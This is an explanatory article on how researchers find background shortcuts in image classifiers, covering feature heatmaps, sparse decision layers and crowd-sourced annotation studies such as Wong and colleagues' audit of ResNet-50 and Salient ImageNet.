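# Finding Background Shortcuts in Image Classifiers by Asking People What Activates a Feature

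## Background: image classifiers, their features and their shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category, such as "ostrich", "purse" or "plate", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a network can label most test photographs correctly for a bad reason. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass is a good predictor of the label "cow", and ordinary training does not discourage the network from using it.

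A feature audit is one way to find such cases. The auditor picks a number the classifier computes internally and shows people the photographs on which that number is highest. The people describe what the photographs have in common, then judge whether it lies on the object or in its surroundings.

### From photograph to class score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. In a convolutional network, the design behind the classic audits, each layer slides small filters over the grids from the layer before and produces new grids. These get coarser along the way. In ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, a photograph 224 pixels on a side ends up as 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells. Each grid belongs to one unit of the network and has high values in the cells where some visual pattern is present. The network then averages each grid into a single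 number. Each of these 2,048 numbers is a *feature*, and together they make up the image's feature vector. (Some work also counts a weighted combination of them, a direction in the 2,048-dimensional space, as a feature.)

The last step is simple arithmetic. The *decision layer* holds one weight for every pairing of a class with a feature. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score of class c as

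S(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) × F(k)

where F(k) is the value of feature k and w(c,k) is its weight for class c. The class with the highest score is the prediction. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes, an operation called softmax. However complicated the earlier layers are, the prediction is a weighted sum of features. With 2,048 terms in each sum it is still hard to read, which is why some researchers refit it as a sparse decision layer, where each class uses only a few features.

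Suppose a toy classifier has two classes, "drake" (a male duck) and "hen", and three features, which respond to water, feathers and a flat bill.

| Feature | Weight for "drake" | Weight for "hen" | Value: drake on a pond | Value: same drake on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| feathers | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| flat bill | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the pond, "drake" scores 2.0 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 4.6 and "hen" scores 2.2, so the classifier predicts "drake" with a probability of about 92%. On the lawn, the water term is zero, so "drake" falls to 1.6 while "hen" stays at 2.2. The classifier now predicts "hen", although the bird has not changed. It can also mistake a hen for a drake. A hen beside the pond, with no flat bill, would score 4.0 for "drake" and 2.0 for "hen".

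Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also measure a cue's effect as the fall in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue from the image. For water on the pond, the fall is 3.0. They point out that a cue can have a large effect without changing the predicted label.

Most of the audits concern ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard benchmark for classifiers. It has about 1.3 million training images, roughly 1,300 per class, and another 50 per class for validation. In ordinary training, each photograph has one label for the whole picture. The label "drake" doesn't indicate which pixels are duck and which are pond, so the classifier can give a large weight to any pattern that helps separate the classes.

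### Three displays of a feature

Training does not label a network's features, so people have to work out what each one responds to. Feature 1,456 of one ResNet-50, for example, activates more strongly on images with purse buckles. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) described three displays for interpreting features, which later audits adopted.

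*Top-activating images* are the images in a dataset on which a feature takes its highest values. The auditor runs the whole dataset through the network, sorts the images by the feature's value and keeps the top five or six. These are often not enough to identify the pattern that activates the feature. In one case that Singla and colleagues show, every top image contained sky, water and ground, and any of the three could have been the pattern.

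A *heatmap* helps identify which part of a photograph activates a feature. It uses the feature's 7 by 7 grid from just before the averaging step. The auditor rescales the grid's values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour, with red for the highest values. Since the feature is the average of the grid, the red cells contributed most to its value. In the ambiguous case, the red cells were on the ground. Zhou and colleagues devised the technique for whole classes, adding up all the grids according to their weights for a class, but a feature audit needs only one grid.

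Each cell in the picture stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the edges of a red patch are only approximate. The rescaling also runs separately for each image, so a photograph that barely activates the feature gets a patch just as red as one that activates it very strongly.

Sometimes the red area of a heatmap covers two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it in an example from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A *feature attack* can help in such cases. Starting from a top-activating image, a program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats this up to several hundred times. The result is a distorted photograph that exaggerates whatever the feature responds to, which in the cougar picture was the wires.

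Feature attacks work badly on standard networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues easily increased the activation of a feature in a standard network, but the resulting images tended to look meaningless or much like the starting image. They also made pairs of images that looked nothing alike but had almost the same feature vector. The features of a standard network evidently respond in part to faint pixel patterns that people do not notice.

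Audits therefore usually take their features from a *robust model*, a classifier trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Robust training minimises the average of the worst error that any small change to each image can cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label, L the error (the "loss") and δ the change to the image, whose size may not exceed ε. The ResNet-50 in the audits by Singla and co-workers used a limit of 3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about two steps out of 255, which is hard to see. Features that such a change can overturn are of little use under this objective, and the remaining features tend to respond to things people can also see. When Engstrom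 and colleagues altered different starting images to maximise a feature of a robust model, the same recognisable pattern appeared in them. It also appeared in the natural test images that activated the feature most.

Robust models have more readable features, but they are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and most classifiers in use are not robust. When an audit uses features from a robust model to study another classifier, Singla and colleagues advise treating those features as attributes of the data, which may not be part of the other classifier's internal workings. Much of the later argument about these audits depends on this distinction.

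### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the setting changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they use it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

The best-known example of a background shortcut is the cow on the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five tags included "water" and "beach" but no animal. The service tagged another beach scene "mammal" but not "cow". These three photographs illustrate the problem but don't give an error rate, and retellings have exaggerated the result.

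In the same paper, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras and tested it on the same species. It got 19% of images wrong at the cameras it had trained on and 41% wrong at nine new cameras in the same region. Backgrounds probably don't explain the whole increase, because lighting also differs between sites, and the error still rose from 8% to 20% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery.

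Chest X-rays provide a better-controlled case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images were labelled positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

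Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Part of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Retellings tend to mention only the token, but it was not necessary. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the network's final grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with near certainty.

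To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was hurting the network's performance in Indiana, the researchers built training sets that varied only in how the cases were divided between the two training hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, which made the shortcut stronger, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

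DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

### Why test accuracy does not expose them

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This can expose a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on shortcuts, because a random split gives both parts the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues show this with drawings of stars and moons, where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number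 of white pixels all separate the two classes, so accuracy on a test set drawn in the same way cannot show which of these a network uses. The simple network they trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

Waterbirds is a benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, and on about 95% of any test set with the same mix. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background exposes this shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report that a ResNet-50 scores 93.6% overall and 74.9% in its worst group. When they left the mismatched birds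 out of training, accuracy in the worst group dropped to 33.4%.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group without training on the benchmark, when Roder and Schweighofer instructed it to ignore the background. Such a gap is consistent with reliance on backgrounds but does not prove it, since some groups of birds may be harder to classify.

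ImageNet has the same weakness, though its size is debatable. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and covered up the objects. Networks trained on what was left still labelled 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower when a pasted-in background came from a random class than when it came from the right one. This loss was moderate, and it tended to be smaller for more accurate networks. The problem also seems to be concentrated in particular classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that several models of a more recent design rely strongly on watermarks or background artefacts for many images in certain ImageNet classes.

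Testing on data from another source can reveal shortcuts, as the Indiana radiographs did, but only those that stop working on the new data. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts keep working. For example, a network can infer a patient's sex from a radiograph taken at any hospital, and if men and women have different rates of disease everywhere, relying on sex will still raise the network's test score.

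### The need to guess first

Nearly all of these tests also began with somebody suspecting a shortcut. To build Waterbirds, for example, researchers had to think of backgrounds as a possible shortcut before pasting any in. Singla and Feizi say that people in earlier work generally listed possible shortcuts, then paid for labels marking which images contained them, and sometimes had to collect new pictures, such as cows on beaches, to test the idea. This is very expensive for 1,000 classes and more than a million images, and it can only find shortcuts that are on the list.

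The X-ray study has an example of a shortcut that researchers would not have listed in advance. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without a single error on the test images. Zech and colleagues noticed only when they went through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored one department's images with the brightness inverted.

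A feature audit starts with the features that contribute most to a class's score. The auditor then asks people what each feature responds to, and whether that is part of the object (a "core" feature) or only accompanies it (a "spurious" one). This can reveal shortcuts nobody thought of in advance, as long as someone can recognise them from a handful of pictures.

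## The task: describe the shared pattern, then say where it lies

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) audited the features of a ResNet-50 in two steps. They gave the network a sparse decision layer, then paid people to look at the images that activated the features that layer still used and describe what they saw.

The sparse layer gives an auditor fewer weights to inspect. The original layer has about two million, too many for anyone to check the top-activating images for each one. An auditor could inspect only the largest weights, but it would then be unclear how much of the decision those weights account for.

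### From 2,048 features per class to about 20

Refitting does not change the rest of the network. The researchers run the training images through the network and keep the feature vectors. They rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the weights will be comparable, and then fit new weights to the rescaled features.

The fitting method is the elastic net, a standard technique from statistics. In its simplest form, for predicting a single number, it solves

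minimise over β: (1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ × [ α Σₖ |βₖ| + (1 − α) × ½ Σₖ βₖ² ]

Here N is the number of images, xᵢ is the feature vector of image i, yᵢ is the number to predict, β is the list of weights and β₀ is a constant. The part before the plus sign is the prediction error. For a classifier, a classification loss replaces it. The part in square brackets is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its strength.

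The absolute values in the penalty make the layer sparse. At each step of the fitting, they shrink every weight by the same fixed amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. If the amount is 0.10, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.40 and a weight of 0.08 becomes zero. A feature stays in the layer only if using it lowers the error by enough to offset the penalty.

The squared penalty shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so on its own it would make small weights smaller without removing them. It helps with features that rise and fall together. If two features in a network both respond to water, a penalty on absolute values alone may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, whereas adding the squared penalty tends to bring both into the layer together. The setting α balances the two penalties. Wong and colleagues set it to 0.99 when they timed their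 software, which leaves the squared penalty a small role.

When λ is high enough, every weight is zero and the classifier ignores the image. As λ falls, more features enter the layer and accuracy generally improves. The researchers solve the problem for 100 values of λ, measure each layer's accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images, and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. Existing software was too slow at the scale of ImageNet, so they wrote their own, which goes through all 100 values in about six hours on one graphics card.

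An accurate ImageNet classifier needs only about 20 features per class. That reduces the two million weights to roughly 20,000. For a standard ResNet-50, accuracy falls from 74.03% to 72.24%.

### Do the top features carry the decision?

A short list of features is useful to an auditor only if the classifier's decisions depend mostly on those features. Wong and colleagues checked this by restricting each classifier to the ten features with the largest weights, then by removing only those ten. "Dense" here means the original kind of decision layer.

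| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dense: all | Dense: top 10 only | Dense: without top 10 | Sparse: all | Sparse: top 10 only | Sparse: without top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Wider standard network | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |

The standard ResNet-50 with a dense layer labels 58% of images correctly using only its top ten features, and still labels 55% correctly without them. An auditor who inspected only those ten would not learn what the other 2,038 contribute. With the sparse layer, the classifier reaches almost its full accuracy using only the top ten and mostly fails without them.

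The contrast was even larger in a classifier for ten kinds of scene, such as "ski slope" and "laundromat". With its dense layer, removing the top ten features lowered accuracy only from 83.30% to 81.20%. With a sparse layer, the same removal lowered it from 77.40% to 10.00%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Sparsity helped less with the robust model, which matters because many audits take their features from robust models. Ten features gave 45.82% accuracy out of a possible 59.99%. One likely reason is that a robust model needs more features per class. In another experiment, the researchers fitted a sparse layer to a robust ResNet-50, and it used 39 features per class on average, so a list of ten would leave most of them out. The wider network is also an exception, but for the opposite reason, since the top ten features of its dense layer already came within five points of full accuracy.

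A classifier with a sparse layer has the same features as the original but new weights, so a shortcut in one may be weaker or absent in the other. The clearest evidence comes from a text model that flags toxic comments. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to it and found that words for identity groups counted strongly as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original model classified the same comments as non-toxic 62.2% of the time, so it had the same fault, though to a somewhat lesser degree.

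Researchers have since gone further and made whole networks sparse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to compute in simpler, more traceable steps. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an account of the same project, such models are extremely expensive to train and run. Refitting only the last layer costs much less, but it leaves the features as hard to understand as before, so annotators are needed to interpret them.

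### Six photographs and five questions

With text, a researcher can add or delete a word and see how the output changes. Photographs are not already divided into parts that people have names for, so Wong and colleagues asked people to find the parts.

They used a standard ResNet-50, once with its dense decision layer and once with the sparse one. For each version, they drew 1,000 random pairs of classes that had a feature in common. The feature had to matter to both classes, meaning that its weight for each was above 5% of the maximum. For each class in the pair, they took the three images on which the feature's activation was highest.

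The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each saw six photographs in two groups, with the name of the class above each group. In the sample task that the researchers published, the classes were "marimba/xylophone" and "ice lolly/lolly". The annotator then answered five questions:

1. Do the six images have a prominent pattern in common? (The instructions gave "red color" and "mountains" as examples of a pattern.)
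2. How confident are you, from 0 to 3?
3. What is the pattern, in a few words?
4. Is it part of the marimbas, or is it in their surroundings?
5. Is it part of the ice lollies, or is it in their surroundings?

Anyone who saw no common pattern skipped the last three. The instructions gave two examples to distinguish an object from its surroundings. A wheel is part of a car, while a road is part of its surroundings, and a leg is part of a chair, while a pillow is not. The study counts a pattern in the surroundings as a "spurious correlation" and a pattern on the object as "non-spurious".

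Annotators judged the location separately for each class because one pattern can be on the object in one class and beside it in another. For example, they labeled the pattern of a feature shared by "suit" and "groom" as non-spurious for "suit" and spurious for "groom".

Five people did each task, and each was paid seven cents per task, or about $700 in total for all 2,000 tasks. The researchers discarded blank answers and removed anyone who left more than 80% of their tasks blank. They kept only tasks that at least three people had answered, and decided each one by a majority vote weighted by confidence.

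### Why the photographs come from two classes

The annotators in this task had no heatmaps or feature attacks, so nothing showed them which part of a photograph had activated the feature. They had to narrow it down from the selection of photographs they were given.

Photographs from a single class would make it hard to tell which shared pattern activates the feature. Three pictures of people snorkelling might all show blue water, a mask, a breathing tube and part of a face. An annotator could truthfully name any of these, even if only one is related to the feature. If the other three pictures show whales and activate the same feature, the annotator can rule out the mask, tube and face, which leaves water as the obvious candidate. *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the study by the same researchers, explains that they chose this design because images from one class may share many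 patterns, only some of which activate the feature.

The method narrows down what the shared pattern could be, but doesn't always identify it. Snorkellers and whales have water in common, but also the colour blue and perhaps an open horizon. The method works best when the two classes are very different, such as marimbas and ice lollies. The researchers selected at random, so they couldn't control how different the classes were, and classes that use the same feature are often similar.

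One drawback is that a feature could enter the study only if it had a substantial weight in two classes. If a classifier used a watermark to recognise only one class, this task would never show the watermark to anyone.

### More patterns found, a smaller share in the surroundings

With the sparse layer, annotators identified the pattern behind a feature in 20% more cases than with the dense layer, and they placed a smaller fraction of the identified patterns in the surroundings. The most common descriptions for the sparse layer concerned the colour and shape of objects, but some concerned backgrounds. Annotators linked "ballplayer" to a chain-link fence and "snorkel" to water, and the researchers could make the sparse classifier predict those classes by editing the fence or the water into other photographs.

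Wong and colleagues call the lower spurious fraction interesting but do not explain it. Sparsity cannot have made any given feature easier to read, because both layers work on the same 2,048 features and annotators saw images without weights. Annotators saw a different set of those features for each layer, so the sparse layer must have selected features that were easier to name and whose patterns were more often on the object.

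The order in which features enter the layer as λ falls gives some support for this. Early features improve accuracy most relative to the penalty they add. In the examples the researchers looked at, they also seemed closer in meaning to the class than later ones. That makes sense if an object's own parts are usually the best guide to its label, while backgrounds give weaker hints that a dense layer can combine from many features. A sparse layer would drop many of these hints. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an impression from sample images, and the researchers did not test it directly.

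However, the elastic net keeps whatever features predict the label in the training images, whether they respond to the object or the background. For the class "quill", the sparse layer of a robust model used features including one for a feather-like texture and another that seemed to respond to a glass bottle in the background, presumably for ink. If most quills in the data appear with an inkwell, the inkwell feature improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for using it.

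It would also be a mistake to read the lower fraction as a smaller number of spurious features. The fraction counts only patterns that somebody identified. Suppose annotators name a pattern for 40 of 100 dense-layer features and place 16 of them in the surroundings, which is 40%. With the sparse layer they name 60 and place 18 in the surroundings. The fraction has fallen to 30%, but the audit has found two more spurious features than before. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

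The practical gain for an auditor is the higher rate of identification, since a feature that nobody can describe gives no information about shortcuts. The lower spurious fraction is harder to use, because refitting may have lowered it by removing some dependence on backgrounds. If so, an audit of the sparse classifier would understate the original's dependence on them.

### Can people predict the classifier from its features?

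People can find patterns that are not there, and they may describe what they know a marimba looks like instead of what the classifier uses. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which annotators had to predict what a classifier would do without knowing the class.

For this they used a robust ResNet-50, whose features are easier to display. They picked 100 classes at random. For each task they chose five features that had a substantial weight in the class and showed a synthetic image for each, optimised to activate that feature strongly. The feature's importance, on a scale from 0 to 100, appeared below each image. The annotator then saw three photographs and chose the one that best matched the five patterns. The right answer was the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability of being in the hidden class, whether or not it was.

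The researchers ranked images by probability for the class and picked one photograph from the top 0.01%, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. This kept all three somewhat relevant, since a random image would almost certainly not belong to the class.

Over about 1,000 tasks for each layer, annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse layer's advantage did not depend on the photograph being a good example of the class. When the right answer came from the hidden class, annotators scored 72.2% with the sparse layer and 44.0% with the dense one. When it came from another class, they scored 57.3% and 30.6%.

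The last comparison is the most useful for auditing, because a shortcut becomes visible when the classifier gives a high probability to an image of the wrong thing. In such cases, people who had seen five features of the sparse layer predicted the classifier's preference far better than chance.

Part of the gap between the layers may come from how much of the decision the sampled features cover, rather than how readable they are. The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class, so five of them were a fair sample. A dense layer can spread its weight over many more, so five random ones may account for little of the decision even if each is clear. An auditor needs both readability and coverage, but because the test measures them together, the dense layer's result does not show that people failed to understand the features they saw.

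Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, praised the design in the Alignment Newsletter for keeping people's prior knowledge out of the results, but thought the scores were only a first step. Shah wrote that if people really understood the model, one would hope for scores of 95% or more. That seems a fair standard for claiming that people understand a classifier, but lower scores can be enough for an audit, which only has to produce suspicions worth checking.

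A third experiment looked at mistakes. For each wrong prediction, the researchers compared how much every feature contributed to the predicted class and to the true one:

γₖ = w(p,k) × F(k) − w(t,k) × F(k)

where p is the predicted class and t is the true class. The feature with the highest γ did most to cause the error. In the earlier example of a hen beside a pond, water contributes 3.0 to "drake" and nothing to "hen". Set the water feature to zero and the score for "drake" drops from 4.0 to 1.0, below the 2.0 for "hen", so the label becomes correct. In over 30% of the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero fixed the label in this way. For the robust model the figure was 26%, or 5,673 images.

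The researchers sampled 1,330 of those images and showed annotators each photograph with synthetic images for two features. One was the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other was either the feature behind the error or a random one. Annotators did not know either class. They said the feature behind the error matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. They also judged it a better match than the feature for the true class 60.1% of the time. So people could usually see the pattern that misled the classifier in the photograph. But recognising a pattern next to a synthetic image of it is easier than naming it from six photographs, so this does not show how often the descriptions in the main task were right.

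### The argument that a feature audit makes

When annotators place a pattern in the surroundings, the auditor would like to conclude that the classifier relies on a shortcut. That conclusion needs four premises, in this study and in any other feature audit:

1. The features that the auditor inspected drive the classifier's decision.
2. The top-activating images have one pattern in common that people can name, and this pattern is what activates the feature.
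3. A pattern in the surroundings is one that the class should not rest on.
4. Changing the pattern in an image changes the classifier's output.

The sparse decision layer is meant to make premise 1 true. For the standard ResNet-50 it largely succeeds, since ten features give nearly all of the accuracy. Other audits choose features differently. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), for instance, uses the five features of a robust model that best predict each class. Those features may not account for most of the class's score, and they may have no counterpart in the classifier someone wants to check.

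Premise 2 contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. Annotators may correctly agree that all six photographs show water, while the feature responds to the horizon. *Debuggable Deep Networks* states the expectation that images activating the same feature should have a pattern in common, and that annotators should be able to identify it. But there may be no single pattern to find, for example if the feature responds to two unrelated things. When annotators answer "no" to the first question, the auditor cannot tell whether the images lack a common pattern or the pattern was too hard to see.

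Premise 3 is a judgment about what the classifier ought to use, and no experiment on the classifier can establish it. *Debuggable Deep Networks* concedes that a spurious correlation is difficult to define precisely and that the definition depends on context. It says the researchers chose theirs because it was objective and easy for annotators to assess. An annotator paid seven cents can judge whether a cue is part of the object. But a cue is a shortcut if it will fail when the setting changes. That depends on where the classifier will be used, and the annotators had no information about that.

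Premise 4 does not follow from the first two. Even if water raises a feature, and that feature has a large weight for "snorkel", removing the water may not lower the score for "snorkel". The arithmetic of the decision layer guarantees that lowering the feature lowers the score only if everything else stays the same. Removing water from a photograph also changes other features, and some of those changes may push the score back up. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) raises a stricter version of this doubt about audits of the whole of ImageNet. It argues that it was unclear whether the spurious features those audits had found were harmful, meaning that the feature alone triggers the decision for the class.

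An auditor can test premise 4 directly by editing photographs, as Wong and colleagues did with the fence and the water. If adding a fence to pictures of basketball and tennis players reliably changes the prediction to "ballplayer", the classifier relies on fences, and it no longer matters much which feature is responsible or whether the annotators described it perfectly. In that case, the audit only had to suggest what to test. But the researchers edited images by hand for only some of the patterns, and they report the results as representative examples without a success rate. For the other patterns that annotators placed in the surroundings, the argument still depends on every premise.

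People often add to this argument the claim that the audit finds most of a classifier's shortcuts, but that claim needs its own evidence. Even if all four premises are true of every feature that annotators flagged, the audit could still have missed most of the shortcuts. In this study, the sparse layer has about 20 features for each of 1,000 classes, or about 20,000 feature-class pairs. Each task covered one feature in two classes, so 1,000 tasks covered at most 2,000 pairs, a tenth of the total.

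## Can people name what activates a feature?

A feature audit works only if annotators can name the pattern that activates a feature, which may not be the most noticeable thing the photographs share. Wong and colleagues showed their paid annotators only plain photographs from two classes. Singla and Feizi object that photographs from different classes can still share several patterns, and that nothing in the task showed annotators which one activated the feature.

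Heatmaps reduce the number of candidates, as they did for the photographs of sky, water and ground, but sometimes the red area covers different things in different pictures. In a set of monkey photographs from Singla and colleagues, it covered the body in one picture, the tail in another and the face in a third. A feature attack on the same pictures amplified the limbs and tail, so the researchers concluded that the feature responds to those.

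The researchers picked these cases to show what each display can do. They needed a larger sample to find out how often people can describe a feature.

### A crowd describes 1,200 features

Singla and colleagues ran their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took 60 classes grouped by true label and 60 grouped by the classifier's prediction, and each set included classes with high, middling and low error rates. For each class, they selected the ten features of a robust ResNet-50 that were most closely linked statistically to the classifier's errors. This gave 1,200 displays, though some features may have been selected for more than one class.

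Each display showed the top-activating images, their heatmaps and their feature attacks. Annotators described the feature in at most three words, then in at most fifteen. They also rated how easy the feature was to understand and how confident they were, and chose the part of the display that had helped most. Five people completed each display, except for 29 displays that only four completed. The 312 annotators gave 5,971 answers and earned 50 cents per answer.

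For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, ease and confidence ratings both averaged above 3. People chose heatmaps as the most useful part in 43% of answers, feature attacks in 18%, and the two together in 32%. The remaining 7% of answers were "None", and "None" won the majority vote for only 0.92% of features, or about 11.

"None" was an answer to the question of which display helped, so that last figure doesn't imply a success rate of 99%. Someone who found the heatmap helpful could still have written down the wrong pattern, and the researchers didn't check the descriptions against the features. They cite the figure as evidence that their method explains a large number of features. They also argue that engineers would do better than crowd workers, who rarely see such displays, which may be true but doesn't show how often either group describes a feature correctly.

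Annotators' written reasons in the later Salient ImageNet study are weak evidence about which display people needed, although they seem to show an even stronger preference for heatmaps. Singla and Feizi counted more than 1,200 uses of "highlighted", their label for the heatmaps, and only 29 of "amplified", their label for the feature attacks. These counts show that people followed the instructions, which allowed them to ignore the feature attacks unless the red region overlapped several objects. The question itself also asked about the red region in the "Highlighted visual attributes", and the researchers rejected short or generic reasons, which gave people a motive to repeat the question's wording.

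### Ease is not agreement

If five people independently give the same description, that is some evidence that they have found something real. To measure agreement, Singla and colleagues used software that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. They averaged the lists for the words in each description, then compared every pair of descriptions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This lets "digit" and "number" count as near agreement.

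They published ten examples, five that annotators had found easy and five that they had found difficult. Here are four of them:

| Class | Annotators' rating | Short descriptions | Agreement, short | Agreement, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greenhouse | easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| scuba diver | easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 | 0.38 |
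| pole | difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| great white shark | difficult | structure; high contrast lines; psychedelic colors; triangle | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Agreement between the long descriptions averages 0.42 for both the five easy examples and the five difficult ones. Ten examples are too few to establish much, but they show that people can find a feature easy to describe and still describe it differently. Some answers, such as "psychedelic colors", seem to describe the distortions in the feature attack rather than anything in the photographs.

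The scores are hard to interpret. Agreement was higher for long descriptions than for short ones, which could mean that people converge when they have room to explain. Averaging could also account for part of the difference, since averaging over many words tends to lose what was distinctive about each one.

People can also disagree on a feature's name but agree on its location. For one feature of the class "ruffed grouse", Singla and Feizi quote annotators who mentioned the feathers, the wing or just the bird, but all five annotators placed the feature on the main object. A vague description may be enough for an auditor who only wants to separate objects from surroundings, but not for someone who wants to edit the pattern out of a photograph and test the effect.

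### Does the pattern last beyond the first five pictures?

Five or six pictures could share something by accident. To check for this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images in a class with the highest activations of a feature, and showed people the top five and bottom five with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 features that annotators had marked as spurious, a majority said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

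The follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended this to the top 260 images, about a fifth of each class. A feature passed if most annotators found the heatmaps consistent both within and between three sets of five pictures. Of 5,000 class-feature pairs, 95.3% passed. Core features passed 96.5% of the time and spurious features 86.8%, so the spurious ones, which matter most in a search for shortcuts, failed almost four times as often.

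This is good evidence that most of these features do not depend on a fluke in the first five images. But all 260 images came from one class, so patterns that occur together in that class will occur together throughout the set. If nearly every drake in the data is on a pond, ripples, reflections and the colour blue will appear together in nearly every image.

### Predicting which picture activates the feature

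In a stricter test, people use what they have learned about a feature to predict its response to new pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using features from the inner layers of Inception V1, an older ImageNet classifier. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a feature strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

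The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images optimised to activate the feature. With no references, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, which is encouraging for audits that rely on crowd workers. The number of reference pictures also mattered, and accuracy was 73% with only a single strongly activating photograph.

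These scores are much better than you would expect from the description study. However, Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature's range, so participants never had to separate a strong response from a moderate one. The researchers also say they were often surprised when participants chose the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

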